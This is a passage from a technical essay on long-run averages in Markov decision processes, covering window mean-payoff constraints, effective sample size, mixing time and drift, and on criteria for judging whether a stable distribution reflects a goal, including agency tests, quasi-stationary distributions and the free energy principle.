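When β is close to zero, the risk-adjusted cost is close to the ordinary average. A larger β gives more weight to the worst runs. Suppose one policy always costs 0.3, and another costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The second has the lower average cost, 0.1, and remains the better choice until β reaches about 2.5. At β = 10, the second policy's risk-adjusted cost is 0.77, so the first is clearly better.

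Another test of the method used a grid of 100 squares, some of them difficult terrain where the agent could get stuck. The cost measured how unevenly the agent spread its time. With β = 0.001, the average cost over 128 runs was 0.167 and the worst was 0.93. With β = 1,000, the agent kept to a corner without difficult terrain, and the average rose to 0.30 while the worst fell to 0.48.

These experiments use discounted shares, which vary from run to run. For long-run shares in a unichain problem, a stationary policy gives almost every run the same score, so β does not affect how such policies rank.

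## Checking whether the pattern holds over finite stretches of time

Even when almost every run spends the right share of time in each state over the long run, the shares over a finite stretch can be far off. The people who depend on the system usually care about a particular week or year. A device that fails once a month on average can fail twice in a fortnight, and its owner will call it unreliable. A shop that receives fresh food at the right average rate, but irregularly, will sometimes throw food away and sometimes run out. To rule out such cases, a designer has to set a condition on stretches of a stated length.

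### One service in every ten steps

*Optimizing Local Satisfaction of Long-Run Average Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Klaška, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) starts with a machine that should run 90% of the time and spend the other 10% in maintenance. At each step, the operator chooses whether to run the machine or maintain it. Ideally, any ten consecutive steps include exactly one maintenance step.

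The first case is stationary policies, which have no memory. If y is the probability that a service continues for another step, a running machine must go into service with probability (1 − y)/9, so that moves into service balance moves out of it. Every such policy with y below 1 gives long-run shares of exactly 90% running and 10% in service.

The best of them has y = 0, so each service lasts one step and a running machine goes into service with probability 1/9. Pick ten consecutive steps at random from a long run. The probability that the only service falls on the first step is 0.1 × (8/9)⁸, because the machine then has to keep running through eight transitions. The last step gives 0.9 × (8/9)⁸ × 1/9, which is the same number. For each of the eight steps in between, the machine has to keep running through only seven transitions. The total is

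2(0.1)(8/9)⁸ + 8(0.1)(8/9)⁷ ≈ 0.43.

The same calculation for other policies gives:

| Policy | No service in ten steps | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service lasts one step (y = 0) | 31% | 43% | 26% |
| Independent choice at each step (y = 0.1) | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Service lasts ten steps on average (y = 0.9) | 81% | 3% | 16% |
| Count nine running steps, then one service | 0% | 100% | 0% |

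All four policies have the same long-run shares. The last one reaches probability 1 because it keeps a count, which takes nine memory states. Klaška and colleagues also give a policy that uses less memory and some randomness, and it has exactly one service in ten steps with probability 0.74.

### Scoring a policy by its finite stretches

To compare policies, Klaška and colleagues let the designer choose a function that scores how bad any set of shares is. The score could be the distance from a target distribution, or 0 if every share is within its bounds and 1 otherwise. For a given n, they take n consecutive steps from a random point in the long run, score the shares in those steps, and average the scores over all the possibilities. The local badness for a horizon d is the lowest of these averages over all n up to d. If the policy has several recurrent classes, the definition uses the one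 with the lowest badness.

Taking the lowest average keeps the counting policy from scoring worse for a horizon of eleven than for ten, which would otherwise happen because ten steps can match 90/10 exactly and eleven can't. A weakness of the definition is that it averages over stretches, so a policy with low local badness can still have a few very bad stretches.

Finding a policy with given long-run shares of time in each state usually takes polynomial time, but finding one that also keeps those shares over a short horizon is NP-hard, even when nothing is random. For example, a technician who has to divide her time equally among 20 machines over every 20 steps must follow a round trip that visits each machine exactly once. Deciding whether a map contains such a trip is NP-complete.

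Klaška and colleagues therefore designed LocalSynt, an algorithm that looks for good policies without guaranteeing the best. Computing local badness exactly was too slow to repeat hundreds of times in a search, since it took about 20 seconds for a horizon of 28 steps and more than 15 minutes for 36. LocalSynt instead minimizes a weighted sum of three quantities that are quick to compute: the badness of the long-run shares, the variation in the time between visits to the same kind of state, and the part of that variation that comes from random choices. It starts with random probabilities and improves them step by step.

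The first experiment used a target of 80% running and 20% maintenance. More memory gave better policies, and so did some weight on regularity, but too much weight gave very bad ones. One of these strictly alternated between running and maintenance, which is perfectly regular but splits the time 50/50.

In the second experiment, an agent moved around a ring of places, and the target shares were in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on. For rings of four to eight places, LocalSynt found policies with lower local badness than two sensible handmade ones. The gap was largest at six places, where LocalSynt's policy scored 0.080 and the handmade policies scored 0.140 and 0.175. The handmade policies matched the target exactly in the long run, while LocalSynt's policies missed it in most cases. When memory is limited, a policy can do better over finite stretches by missing the long-run target. With enough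 memory, a fixed cycle would match the target and also do well over finite stretches.

### Making up a shortfall within a window

A designer who can't accept a few terrible stretches can require every shortfall to end within a fixed time. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013), in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*, introduced this requirement as the window mean-payoff objective, "mean payoff" being another name for the long-run average reward. Let wᵢ be the reward at step i. A run meets the fixed version, with threshold λ and window length ℓ, if from some point on every step i has a j no greater than ℓ with

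(wᵢ + … + wᵢ₊ⱼ₋₁)/j ≥ λ.

The bounded version doesn't specify ℓ, but some single ℓ has to work from that point on.

If a running step earns 1 and a service step earns 0, the counting policy meets a threshold of 0.9 with a window of ten steps. Starting from a service step, the average is 0 after one step, 1/2 after two, 2/3 after three, and 9/10 after ten.

Satisfying the bounded version guarantees a long-run average of at least λ, but the converse fails. Gaba and Guha (2025), in *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes*, give a run with rewards of −1 once, +1 once, −1 twice, +1 twice, −1 three times and so on. Its average tends to zero, because after n rounds the run is about n² steps long and its total reward has never fallen below −n. But an average taken from the start of round n needs 2n steps to return to zero, so no fixed window length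 is long enough for every round.

They also give the example of a power plant that must produce 10 megawatts on average. It could produce 240 megawatts for one hour a day and nothing for the other 23, which is useless to a town that can't store energy. Requiring the average to hold over every one-hour window rules this out.

Random systems often fail window conditions, no matter how good their averages are. Under the memoryless policy with y = 0, the long-run share is 90%, but almost every run contains arbitrarily long stretches that alternate between one service step and one running step. In such a stretch, the average counted from a service step never exceeds 1/2, so no window length guarantees more than 50%. The earlier machine, which breaks down with probability 0.1 and is repaired with probability 0.3, can't guarantee any share above zero because its repairs can last longer than any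 window. For such a machine, it is more useful to measure the fraction of windows that meet the target.

The window condition adds little difficulty when a player can choose actions to counter whatever happens. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a player who can force an average strictly above the threshold, against any opponent, can also meet the bounded version. In a game with S states, where each reward differs from the threshold by a whole number no larger than W, a window of (S − 1)(S·W + 1) steps is always enough if any window is. For ten states and W = 1, that is 99 steps. Bordais, Guha and Raskin (2019), in *Expected Window Mean-Payoff*, describe this as giving up a little average reward for stability. If the player can only force an average equal to the threshold, an opponent may be able to make each recovery take longer than the last, as in the run above.

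The fixed version is also much easier to compute than local badness. If a shortfall that began at step 5 first disappears at step 12, any shortfall that began in between has disappeared by then too. The running total from step 5 was negative until step 12, so the steps from any intermediate point through step 12 must have a positive total. So the agent only has to track the oldest open shortfall, and an algorithm can find a winning policy in time polynomial in the size of the game and the window.

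### Combining guarantees

A window condition sets a minimum, but a designer may also want a high expected value. Bordais and colleagues showed how to maximize the expected window value in an MDP, and *Expectation in Stochastic Games with Prefix-independent Objectives* (2024) extended this to games with both chance and an opponent. Gaba and Guha add a guarantee that holds for every possible run, for almost every run, or with a chosen probability. For a fixed window, all three versions can be solved in polynomial time, so the guarantee makes the problem only slightly harder. The agent needs to randomize only when the guarantee holds with a chosen probability.

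Whether a threshold must be met in every run or only with probability 1 can determine whether any policy can meet the requirement. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) gives an example in which an agent can either stay where it is and meet a modest threshold or try to reach a place with a higher one. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds will do so with probability 1, but in the one run where every attempt fails, it misses even the modest threshold. If it gives up after ten failed attempts, it meets the modest threshold in every run and the higher one with probability 1,023/1,024. Allowing more attempts can bring that probability arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy can meet the higher threshold with probability 1 and still meet the modest one in every run.

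Checking several averages at once is harder. A company may want to limit its average daily spending and keep its income up over each month, rather than only in the long run. *Multiple Mean-Payoff Optimization under Local Stability Constraints* (Klaška, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) points out that average spending of $1,000 a day could mean between $800 and $1,200 a day every month, or it could mean that most months cost nothing and an occasional month at $5,000 a day bankrupts the company. For games against an opponent, Chatterjee and colleagues had already shown that checking several averages over a fixed window takes exponential time in the worst case. For the bounded-window version, the worst-case time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

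Klaška's team therefore again gave up the guarantee of finding the best policy. Their new method scores all the averages in a window together and groups paths that lead to the same score, which makes the calculation fast enough to repeat during the search. In one example, each step in A earns 1 unit of a first payoff and each step in B earns 8 units of a second. The goal is to keep both averages positive and as close to 1 as possible in every window of eight steps. The best policy repeats seven steps in A and one in B, which gives averages of 7/8 and 1 but needs seven memory states. The best deterministic policy with one memory state alternates between A and B, which gives averages of 1/2 and 4. For every memory size below seven states, some randomized policy does better than the best deterministic one.

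They tested the method on 100 problems whose best possible scores they had worked out by hand. Scores ranged from 0 (optimal) to 1 (worst). The best of 500 attempts was optimal in 40% of the problems and scored 0.1 or lower in all of them. Only 27% of individual attempts scored that well, so a designer who uses such a method should run it many times.

### How much a record is worth

So far the transition probabilities have been known. An observer often has only a record of what the machine did, and may have to decide whether running for 71% of 1,000 hours is too little for a machine that should run 75% of the time.

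The hours are not independent, because a machine that is running now will probably be running in an hour. If they were independent, the standard error of the share would be √(0.75 × 0.25/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, and 71% would be almost three standard errors below 75%. For the machine with leaving probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, the correlation between successive hours is 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6, the same factor by which the probability's distance from 0.75 shrank each hour in the earlier calculation. Hours that are k apart have a correlation of 0.6ᵏ.

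*Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes the standard correction, which adds up these correlations to get the integrated autocorrelation time:

1 + 2(0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + …) = 1.6/0.4 = 4.

Dividing the number of observations by this factor gives the effective sample size. The 1,000 hours carry as much information about the share as 250 independent ones, so the standard error is √(0.1875/250), or about 2.7 points. A share of 71% is then only 1.5 standard errors below the 75% target, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance.

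| Machine | Correlation between successive steps | Effective sample size of 1,000 steps | Standard error of the share | Steps needed for a 1-point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves A with 0.1 and B with 0.3 | 0.6 | 250 | 2.7 points | 7,500 |
| Leaves A with 0.01 and B with 0.03 | 0.96 | 20 | 9.6 points | about 92,000 |
| 90/10 machine with y = 0 | −0.11 | 1,250 | 0.8 points | 720 |

The first two machines have the same long-run share, but estimating it to within one percentage point takes more than ten years of records for the slower one, at one step per hour. In the third machine, no service directly follows another, so successive steps partly balance out and the record gives a more precise estimate than the same number of independent observations would.

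The observer usually has to estimate the correlations from the same record. *A comparison of Bayesian sampling algorithms for high-dimensional particle physics and cosmology* (2024) cites a recommendation of at least 400 effective observations before relying on such estimates. The first machine needs 1,600 hours to reach 400, and the second needs 19,600 hours, or more than two years.

Ecologists have the same problem when they map where an animal spends its time. *Clarifying space use concepts in ecology* defines the effective sample size as roughly the number of times the animal crossed its home range during the study. A collar that reports every minute produces 1,440 locations a day, but if a crossing takes a day, those locations count as about one observation. *Too Few, Too Many, or Just Right?* warns that common methods treat successive locations as independent and give no confidence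 intervals. In *Shelter Distribution and Type Affect Space Use of a Desert Reptile*, which followed 18 tortoises over two to four years, a conventional method underestimated home ranges by about half for tortoises with an effective sample size below 53, a group that included almost half the animals.

### Mixing time

The mixing time measures how long a system's starting state strongly affects the probabilities of its later states. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*, define it as the number of steps after which, from any start, the probability of every set of states is within 1/4 of its stationary value. For the first machine in the table, the worst start is the stopped state, from which the probability that the machine is running after t hours is 0.75 × 0.6ᵗ below its stationary value. This difference drops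 below 1/4 after three hours. For the slower machine, it takes 27 hours.

A short mixing time makes a record more informative, but it doesn't mean that a system stays close to its long-run shares over short stretches. The policy that counts nine running steps is periodic, so it has no finite mixing time, yet it keeps the 90/10 split better than any of the random policies.

Estimating the mixing time from a record is difficult because the record has to be much longer than the mixing time itself. Hsu and colleagues prove that this holds even for a chain with two states. If the rarer state might take up as little as 1% of the time, no method can reliably estimate the speed of mixing from 25 steps, since the run may never visit that state. With d states, the run may have to visit each one many times, and more often if the chain mixes slowly.

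They also give the first method for computing an interval that contains the mixing time, at a chosen confidence level, from a single run and without knowing the transition probabilities. The interval's width shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the length of the run. The method assumes that, in the long run, moves between any two states are equally frequent in both directions, which is always true of two-state chains. *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) does not need this assumption and constructs similar intervals for a close substitute for the mixing time. Both methods require the observer to see the full state and assume that the transition probabilities never change.

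### Slow switching

A record that shows only "running" or "stopped" may omit a condition that affects the long-run average. Suppose a factory has a skilled crew that keeps the machine running 95% of the time and a less skilled one that manages 55%. Each crew stays for 10,000 hours on average before the other replaces it, so the machine runs 75% of the time in the long run. An observer who watches for 1,000 hours has about a 90% chance of seeing only one crew. If that is the skilled crew, and its repairs succeed with probability 0.3 each hour, the record will show the machine running about 95% of the time, with an apparent standard error of 1.6 points and no sign that the long-run figure is 20 points lower.

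The crew changes add so much correlation over long periods that it would take about a million hours, or 114 years, to reduce the standard error of the long-run share to two percentage points. The 75% is therefore irrelevant for most purposes, and a manager would do better to set a target for each crew.

Statisticians call this behaviour metastability. The documentation of PyMCMC, a software package for simulating Markov chains, warns that a chain can look as if it has converged and then suddenly move. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that the effective sample size should grow roughly in proportion to the length of a settled run, but that a chain can mix well in one region without exploring the rest. While the skilled crew stayed, the estimated effective sample size would grow as expected.

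Several runs from different starting conditions are a better check. The Gelman–Rubin diagnostic compares the variation between runs with the variation within them. Ten such machines in different factories would probably include some near 95% and some near 55% within the first few weeks. But over 1,000 hours they would look much like the supplier's mixed batch, in which each machine keeps its own share permanently. Only a longer record, or knowledge of how the factories assign their crews, can show which explanation is right.

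### Drift

If the rule itself drifts, a longer record can make the estimate more misleading. Suppose a bearing wears steadily over 10,000 hours, so that the hourly probability of a breakdown rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while repairs succeed with probability 0.3 throughout. The share of time the machine would spend working in the long run falls from 75% to 60%. The whole record gives about 67%, which describes neither the new machine nor the worn one, even though its standard error is less than a point if one treats the rule as fixed.

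The Geweke diagnostic compares an early part of a run with a late part. The first 1,000 hours average about 74% and the last 1,000 about 61%, a clear gap given that the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points. But the two halves of the first 1,000 hours differ by only about one point, with a standard error of more than five. An observer therefore needs long stretches to detect slow drift, and so will notice it late.

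A change of crew also makes the early and late parts of a record differ, so comparing them can't show whether the crew changed or the bearing wore. The manager needs to find out which happened, because the skilled crew may come back, but the bearing will keep wearing until someone replaces it.

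## Judging whether a stable distribution is a goal at all

Even a long record with no sign of drift or slow switching doesn't show that running 75% of the time is the machine's goal. A gas in a sealed box also has stable long-run shares in each half. Suppose each molecule crosses to the other half with probability 0.1 at each step. If someone pumps all the gas into the left half and releases it, the expected share on the left falls to 90%, 82% and 76% over the next three steps and approaches 50%. It approaches 50% from any other arrangement too, so the gas returns to its long-run shares as reliably as the machine does.

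*The ground of optimization* excludes such systems by comparing the size of the target set with the size of its basin. Flint notes that the universe as a whole drifts towards a nearly uniform gas, and that almost all possible states are nearly uniform. The target set is therefore hardly smaller than the basin, so the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. This argument works only when the target is a set of states. If the target is a distribution, the gas's 50/50 split is a single point in the space of distributions, and its basin contains every other distribution.

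### Changing the dynamics

A stronger test is to change the effects of a system's actions instead of changing the state. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy in response. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water well, but it isn't an agent by this test, because it would not grow if someone widened the pipe.

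The main example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and steps left or right, but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so stepping right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will start stepping left. It should also step left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice now sends most steps the wrong way.

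The mouse has to find out about a change before it can adapt. Kenton and colleagues therefore separate interventions on a single trial, such as pushing the mouse once, from interventions on a mechanism, which apply to every trial and give the mouse a chance to learn. Pumping the gas into one half of its box is like pushing the mouse, because it doesn't change the mechanism.

The same test works for a long-run share. Suppose wear doubles the machine's hourly breakdown probability from 0.1 to 0.2. If repairs still succeed with probability 0.3, the share of time running drops to 0.3/0.5 = 60% and stays there. If a regulator, such as a manager who sends more mechanics when the share falls, raises the repair probability to 0.6, the share returns to 0.6/0.8 = 75%. Holding 75% always takes a repair probability three times the breakdown probability:

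| Breakdown probability | Share if repairs stay at 0.3 | Repair probability under the regulator | Share under the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85.7% | 0.15 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.6 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 1 (the maximum) | 66.7% |

The last row is beyond the regulator's range, since a repair probability cannot exceed 1. The top row also matters, because if a machine's share rises from 75% to 86% when breakdowns become rarer, nothing is holding it at 75%.

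Until the breakdown rate changes, the passive machine and the regulated one have the same transition probabilities, so their records are statistically identical at any length. After the rate doubles, about 300 hours of records are usually enough to tell them apart, because their shares then differ by 15 percentage points, with standard errors of about 5 points for the passive machine and 3 for the regulated one. Kenton and colleagues object for a similar reason to a rival definition of agency, under which a system is an agent if an objective gives a compressed description of its behaviour. That definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it could count the rock as an agent.

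A share can also stay the same after a change without any regulation. A catalyst speeds up a reversible chemical reaction equally in both directions, so a mixture that is 75% product at equilibrium stays 75% product. To test for regulation, the experimenter therefore has to change something that would shift the share in a passive system, such as the breakdown rate alone.

An agent needs to know much less to adapt to a few changes than to adapt to all of them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves a result about agents that respond optimally to every mixture of local changes to their environment. For almost all environments that satisfy its assumptions, someone who knew all these optimal policies could work out the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences the agent's utility. Such an agent must therefore contain, in some form, a causal model of its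 environment. A regulator that only has to adapt to wear needs just the rule "three times the breakdown probability".

### Absence and retargeting

Another criterion is how much the pattern differs from what would happen without the regulator. In the example, the regulator adds 15 percentage points after the wear. Filan shows in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* that a large difference is not enough. A cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Filan's liver isn't optimizing his income either, even though his bank balance would be much lower without it and it is hard to imagine a change to the liver that would raise the balance much.

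In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan shows that the difference isn't necessary either. He imagines playing Go and trying to win, unaware that a champion behind him will take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing him would improve his side's chances, but he is not trying to lose. Similarly, if a better repair crew on standby would keep the machine running 80% of the time, removing the regular crew would raise the share, even though the regular crew is what holds it at 75%. One commenter replied that the Go player may be optimizing for a different goal, winning by himself, but admitted that any behaviour optimizes for something if the goal can be as complicated as one likes. It seems better to compare the share with what it would be if nobody adjusted the repairs at all.

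The third criterion is how easily one can give the system a different target. Changing a few bits of a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to another place, but no similarly small change makes a ball roll to another spot in its valley. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* defines this property, which Flint calls retargetability, for a grid whose cells live or die by a fixed rule. A pattern of cells is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, some small change to the pattern makes it reach that goal across the same range of surroundings. For example, rotating a "glider gun", which emits small moving patterns, sends them into a different quarter of the grid. The article suggests that retargetability may conflict with robustness, because surroundings that happen to make the small change will redirect the system.

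Retargeting is weak evidence of a goal unless the system also holds the new target. Opening a window wider changes a room's average temperature, but the window does nothing to keep the temperature at the new average. If someone replaces the factor of 3 in the regulated machine's rule with 17/3, the machine will hold a share of 85% even when the breakdown probability changes, though over a narrower range of probabilities than before.

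### Four cases

| System | Returns after a disturbance to its state | Holds its pattern when the dynamics change | Differs from what would happen without the regulator | Easy to retarget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Yes | No | Has no separate regulator | No |
| Bottle cap | No | Only within the strength of the cap | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | In colder weather, but not if the heater cools | Yes | Yes, with a dial |
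| Foraging animal | Yes | For many changes in the food supply | Yes | Partly, for example by training |

The gas fails this test as soon as someone changes its conditions. If a heater keeps the right half of the box at three times the absolute temperature of the left, about three quarters of the molecules collect on the left, and nothing in the gas restores the even split.

The bottle cap scores well only when we compare what happens with it to what happens without it. A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap that has manufacturing arms and is determined to stay on the bottle. Both caps keep the water in under ordinary conditions, but the superintelligent one would keep it in despite a much wider range of interference. This is a good reason to report the range of changes a system can cope with as well as whether it passed.

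The thermostat shows why it matters which quantity is measured. Suppose its heater, if always on, would keep the room 40 degrees warmer than the street. With the dial at 20 degrees, the heater runs 50% of the time when it is 0 degrees outside and 75% of the time when it is −10. The room's average temperature is the same in both cases, but someone who recorded only the heater would see its running time change with the weather and might conclude that nothing was being regulated.

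Kenton and colleagues consider a harsher change, in which the heater starts to cool the room. An existing thermostat keeps the heater on because the room is cold, so the room gets colder. They conclude that the thermostat is an agent only together with its design process, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. They treat most trained reinforcement-learning policies the same way, since a frozen policy does not adapt but retraining in the changed environment would produce a different one. Anyone judging whether a system has a long-run goal therefore has to say whether the system includes whoever built or trained it.

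The animal from the earlier table feeds for 50% of the day. Suppose it needs 600 units of food a day and finds 50 an hour, so it feeds for 12 hours. If food becomes scarcer and it finds only 40 an hour, it has to feed for 15 hours, or 62.5% of the day, to get the same amount. If it does, it is regulating its intake, and the 50% was a by-product of the old food supply. If it still feeds for 12 hours, it has kept its time budget but gets a fifth less food.

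### Systems that visit every state equally often

The tests assume that a system can hold a pattern in the long run. *Defining optimization* raises a worry about ergodic systems that casts doubt on this assumption. A comment under *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* gives a precise version of the worry: in a world with finitely many states and a reversible rule, a run visits all its accessible states equally often, so no long-term optimization is possible.

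A rule is reversible if every state has exactly one predecessor. If a world with finitely many states follows such a rule, it eventually returns to its starting state and then repeats the same cycle forever, spending equal time in each state of the cycle. It therefore spends 1% of its time in any set containing 1% of the cycle's states, whatever the agents inside the world do.

The restriction is even tighter for full states than the comment suggests, because a broad basin can't shrink onto a smaller set of full states even briefly. If 1,000 starting states were all in a target set of 10 states at the same moment, some of them would have merged, and nobody could run the rule backwards from there.

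However, goals usually concern a coarser description of a system, such as whether a machine is running. Suppose a switch has four positions, one of them "home", and a circular belt carries 1,000 memory cells past it. Each cell stores one position, and at each step the switch and the cell in front of it exchange positions. This rule is reversible. If every cell starts with "home" and the switch starts elsewhere, the first exchange brings the switch home and stores its old position in a cell. A thousand steps later, that cell returns and the exchange moves the switch away from home for one step. The switch is therefore at home for 1,000 of every 1,001 steps, even though the whole system visits all its accessible states equally often.

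This share depends on how the system starts. If the cells begin in random positions, the switch is at home only about a quarter of the time. Another commenter on the post pointed out more generally that the accessible states depend on the initial state, so an optimizer that can choose the initial state can influence the long run.

A closed system still can't absorb disturbances indefinitely. Each time someone pushes the switch away from home, one more cell ends up storing a wrong position, and the share at home falls by about a tenth of a percentage point, reaching about 75% after 250 pushes. If someone outside the system keeps resetting the used cells, the switch can stay at home almost all the time despite the pushes. The blank cells act as fuel, which is why Flint suggests assuming that something outside a system supplies its power when analysing it.

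Flint's other suggestion is to require the tendency only up to a time T. This loses little, because equal visits can take an enormous time to matter. If 100 molecules rearranged themselves at random a billion times a second, the average wait for all of them to be in the left half of the box would be about 40 trillion years, which has no practical importance for a manager's target this year.

### Quasi-stationary distributions

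Death sets a much shorter time limit. In a realistic model of an organism, death is the only recurrent class, so the long-run distribution is that of being dead, which nobody would call the organism's goal.

*Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) defines a quasi-stationary distribution as a distribution over living states such that, if a process starts from it, the surviving runs still have the same distribution at any later time.

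Suppose a young fish is either feeding in open water or resting among reeds. Each day a feeding fish moves to the reeds with probability 0.16, falls to a predator with probability 0.10, and otherwise goes on feeding. A resting fish is safe and returns to open water with probability 0.30. If a share p of the living fish are feeding today, then tomorrow a fraction 0.74p + 0.3(1 − p) of today's fish will be feeding and a fraction 1 − 0.1p will be alive. The share stays the same among survivors if

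p = (0.3 + 0.44p) / (1 − 0.1p),

which gives p = 0.6. From then on, 6% of the remaining fish die each day, and the survivors always divide 60/40. Dickman and Vidigal, in *Quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic processes with an absorbing state*, point out that this is not truly stationary. The ratio between the living states stays constant while probability drains away to the dead state.

A chain with finitely many living states has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution if each of those states can lead to every other and the chain isn't periodic. The survivors approach it from any starting state, but they may not have time to get there. If all the fish start by feeding, the share is 60.1% after ten days and about half of them are still alive, so an observer can see the pattern. Méléard and Villemonais give a population model that settles at a rate of 0.098. With a death rate of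 0.001, nearly every population survives long enough to settle. With a death rate of 0.5, only about three in ten million do, so the quasi-stationary distribution is practically irrelevant.

"Conditioned on survival" can also mean several things:

| Group of fish | Share of time or of fish feeding |
|---|---|
| Fish in water without predators, where the 0.10 becomes another chance to go on feeding | 65% |
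| Fish alive on a given late day | 60% |
| A fish that lives for a very long time, averaged over its life | 55% |

The last two figures differ because some of the fish feeding today will die tomorrow. Fish that live long tend to be those that happened to spend more time in the reeds. The quasi-stationary distribution is thus an ensemble average over the fish alive at one moment, not the time average of a long-lived fish.

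Deaths can also mislead an observer who changes the dynamics. If the daily risk in open water doubles to 0.20, the share of survivors that are feeding falls from 60% to about 54%, even if no fish behaves differently. An observer who counts only living fish might think they have become more cautious. To check, the observer has to follow individual fish, including those that die, and see whether they now leave open water more readily.

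### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle treats an organism's steady-state distribution as a record of what the organism expects and, in effect, prefers. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) starts with a system that follows a fixed rule plus random fluctuations and has reached a distribution p(x) that no longer changes. The surprisal of a state x is −ln p(x), so rare states have high surprisal. Apart from a correction term, the motion due to the rule splits into one part that moves the system towards lower surprisal and another that circulates among states with equal surprisal.

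Suppose a body's temperature x has a normal distribution with a mean of 37 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its surprisal is 2(x − 37)² plus a constant, so the pull back towards 37 is proportional to the deviation. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes this tendency to return to more likely states as how an agent maintains its recognizable form. But a bead on a spring, jostled by the molecules of a liquid, follows the same equation.

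Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, ask whether explaining adaptive behaviour requires rewards. They conclude that optimal policies correspond to prior expectations about the paths that states take. On this account, an animal avoids dehydration because that state would be highly surprising for an animal of its kind.

If we infer a system's preferences from the distribution of its actual behaviour, the two can never differ. When the passive machine runs 75% of the time, the difference in surprisal between its two states is ln 3. When wear cuts its share to 60%, the difference becomes ln 1.5, and on this reading the machine now prefers 60%. This reading therefore can't distinguish the passive machine from the regulated one, but the test of changed dynamics easily can.

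Friston and colleagues accept much of this. They call the principle almost tautological and say that, as mathematics, it can't be falsified. They also note that their formalism initially covers both high- and low-entropy steady states, and they restrict it to low entropy later to describe living things. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, describe the steady-state distribution as the system's phenotype, but say the theory assumes a steady state instead of explaining how the system reaches one. They point out that convection cells in a heated fluid also have a steady state.

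According to Friston and colleagues, only a specific generative model, which gives the probabilities of hidden conditions and of the observations they cause, is falsifiable. A model fixed in advance could set the machine's expected running time at 75%. It would then predict more repairs when breakdowns double, and an experiment could falsify that prediction.

The usual answer to the dark-room objection also relies on a model. The objection is that organisms that minimize surprise should apparently find a dark room and never come out. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats it in a recent book. A review, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, answers that surprise is always relative to a particular creature's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* agrees that most agents would find being shut in a dark room very surprising.

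This answers the objection as stated, but a version of it remains. Suppose an animal's model gives probabilities of 50% to feeding, 30% to resting and 20% to walking. If the animal can choose freely and minimizes only its average surprise, it will feed all the time instead of dividing its time in those proportions, as with the fixed description lengths discussed earlier. In Friston's physical version, random fluctuations prevent this. If an agent can suppress the fluctuations, the theorist has to add something, such as hunger as part of the state or a reward for variety.

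The free energy principle divides the world into internal states, external states and a boundary, called the Markov blanket. It requires the internal and external states to be independent once the boundary's state is known. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) asserts the principle's best-known claim, which is that one can interpret anything that reaches a nonequilibrium steady state as performing an elementary kind of Bayesian inference.

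The mathematics behind this claim has met serious criticism. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) gives a counterexample to the original version of the central lemma and shows that different papers define the blanket in ways that aren't equivalent, though it adds that these problems don't rule out the general ideas. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) studies simple linear systems and finds that the required conditions hold only in a very narrow range of cases, which need a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have. It also finds that the slope of the free energy is a poor guide to what a particular system will do next, because the argument replaces the change in the average state with an average of changes that ignores the system's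 history.

Defenders have given several replies. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) says that one of the conditions Aguilera and colleagues found to be rare comes from a reading that is not completely faithful to the principle. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) points to a version of the principle that describes whole paths and needs no steady state. That version avoids some of the difficulties, but without a steady state it gives no reason to treat a stationary distribution as a goal.

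*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) divides systems into several kinds and attributes apparent agency only to "strange" ones, which can be described as inferring their own actions. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) defends the free energy principle against critics who argue that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket, but agrees with them that the principle is at its core a modelling method. If so, the method's fit to a system is not evidence that the system has a goal.

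### Essential variables, persistence and plasticity

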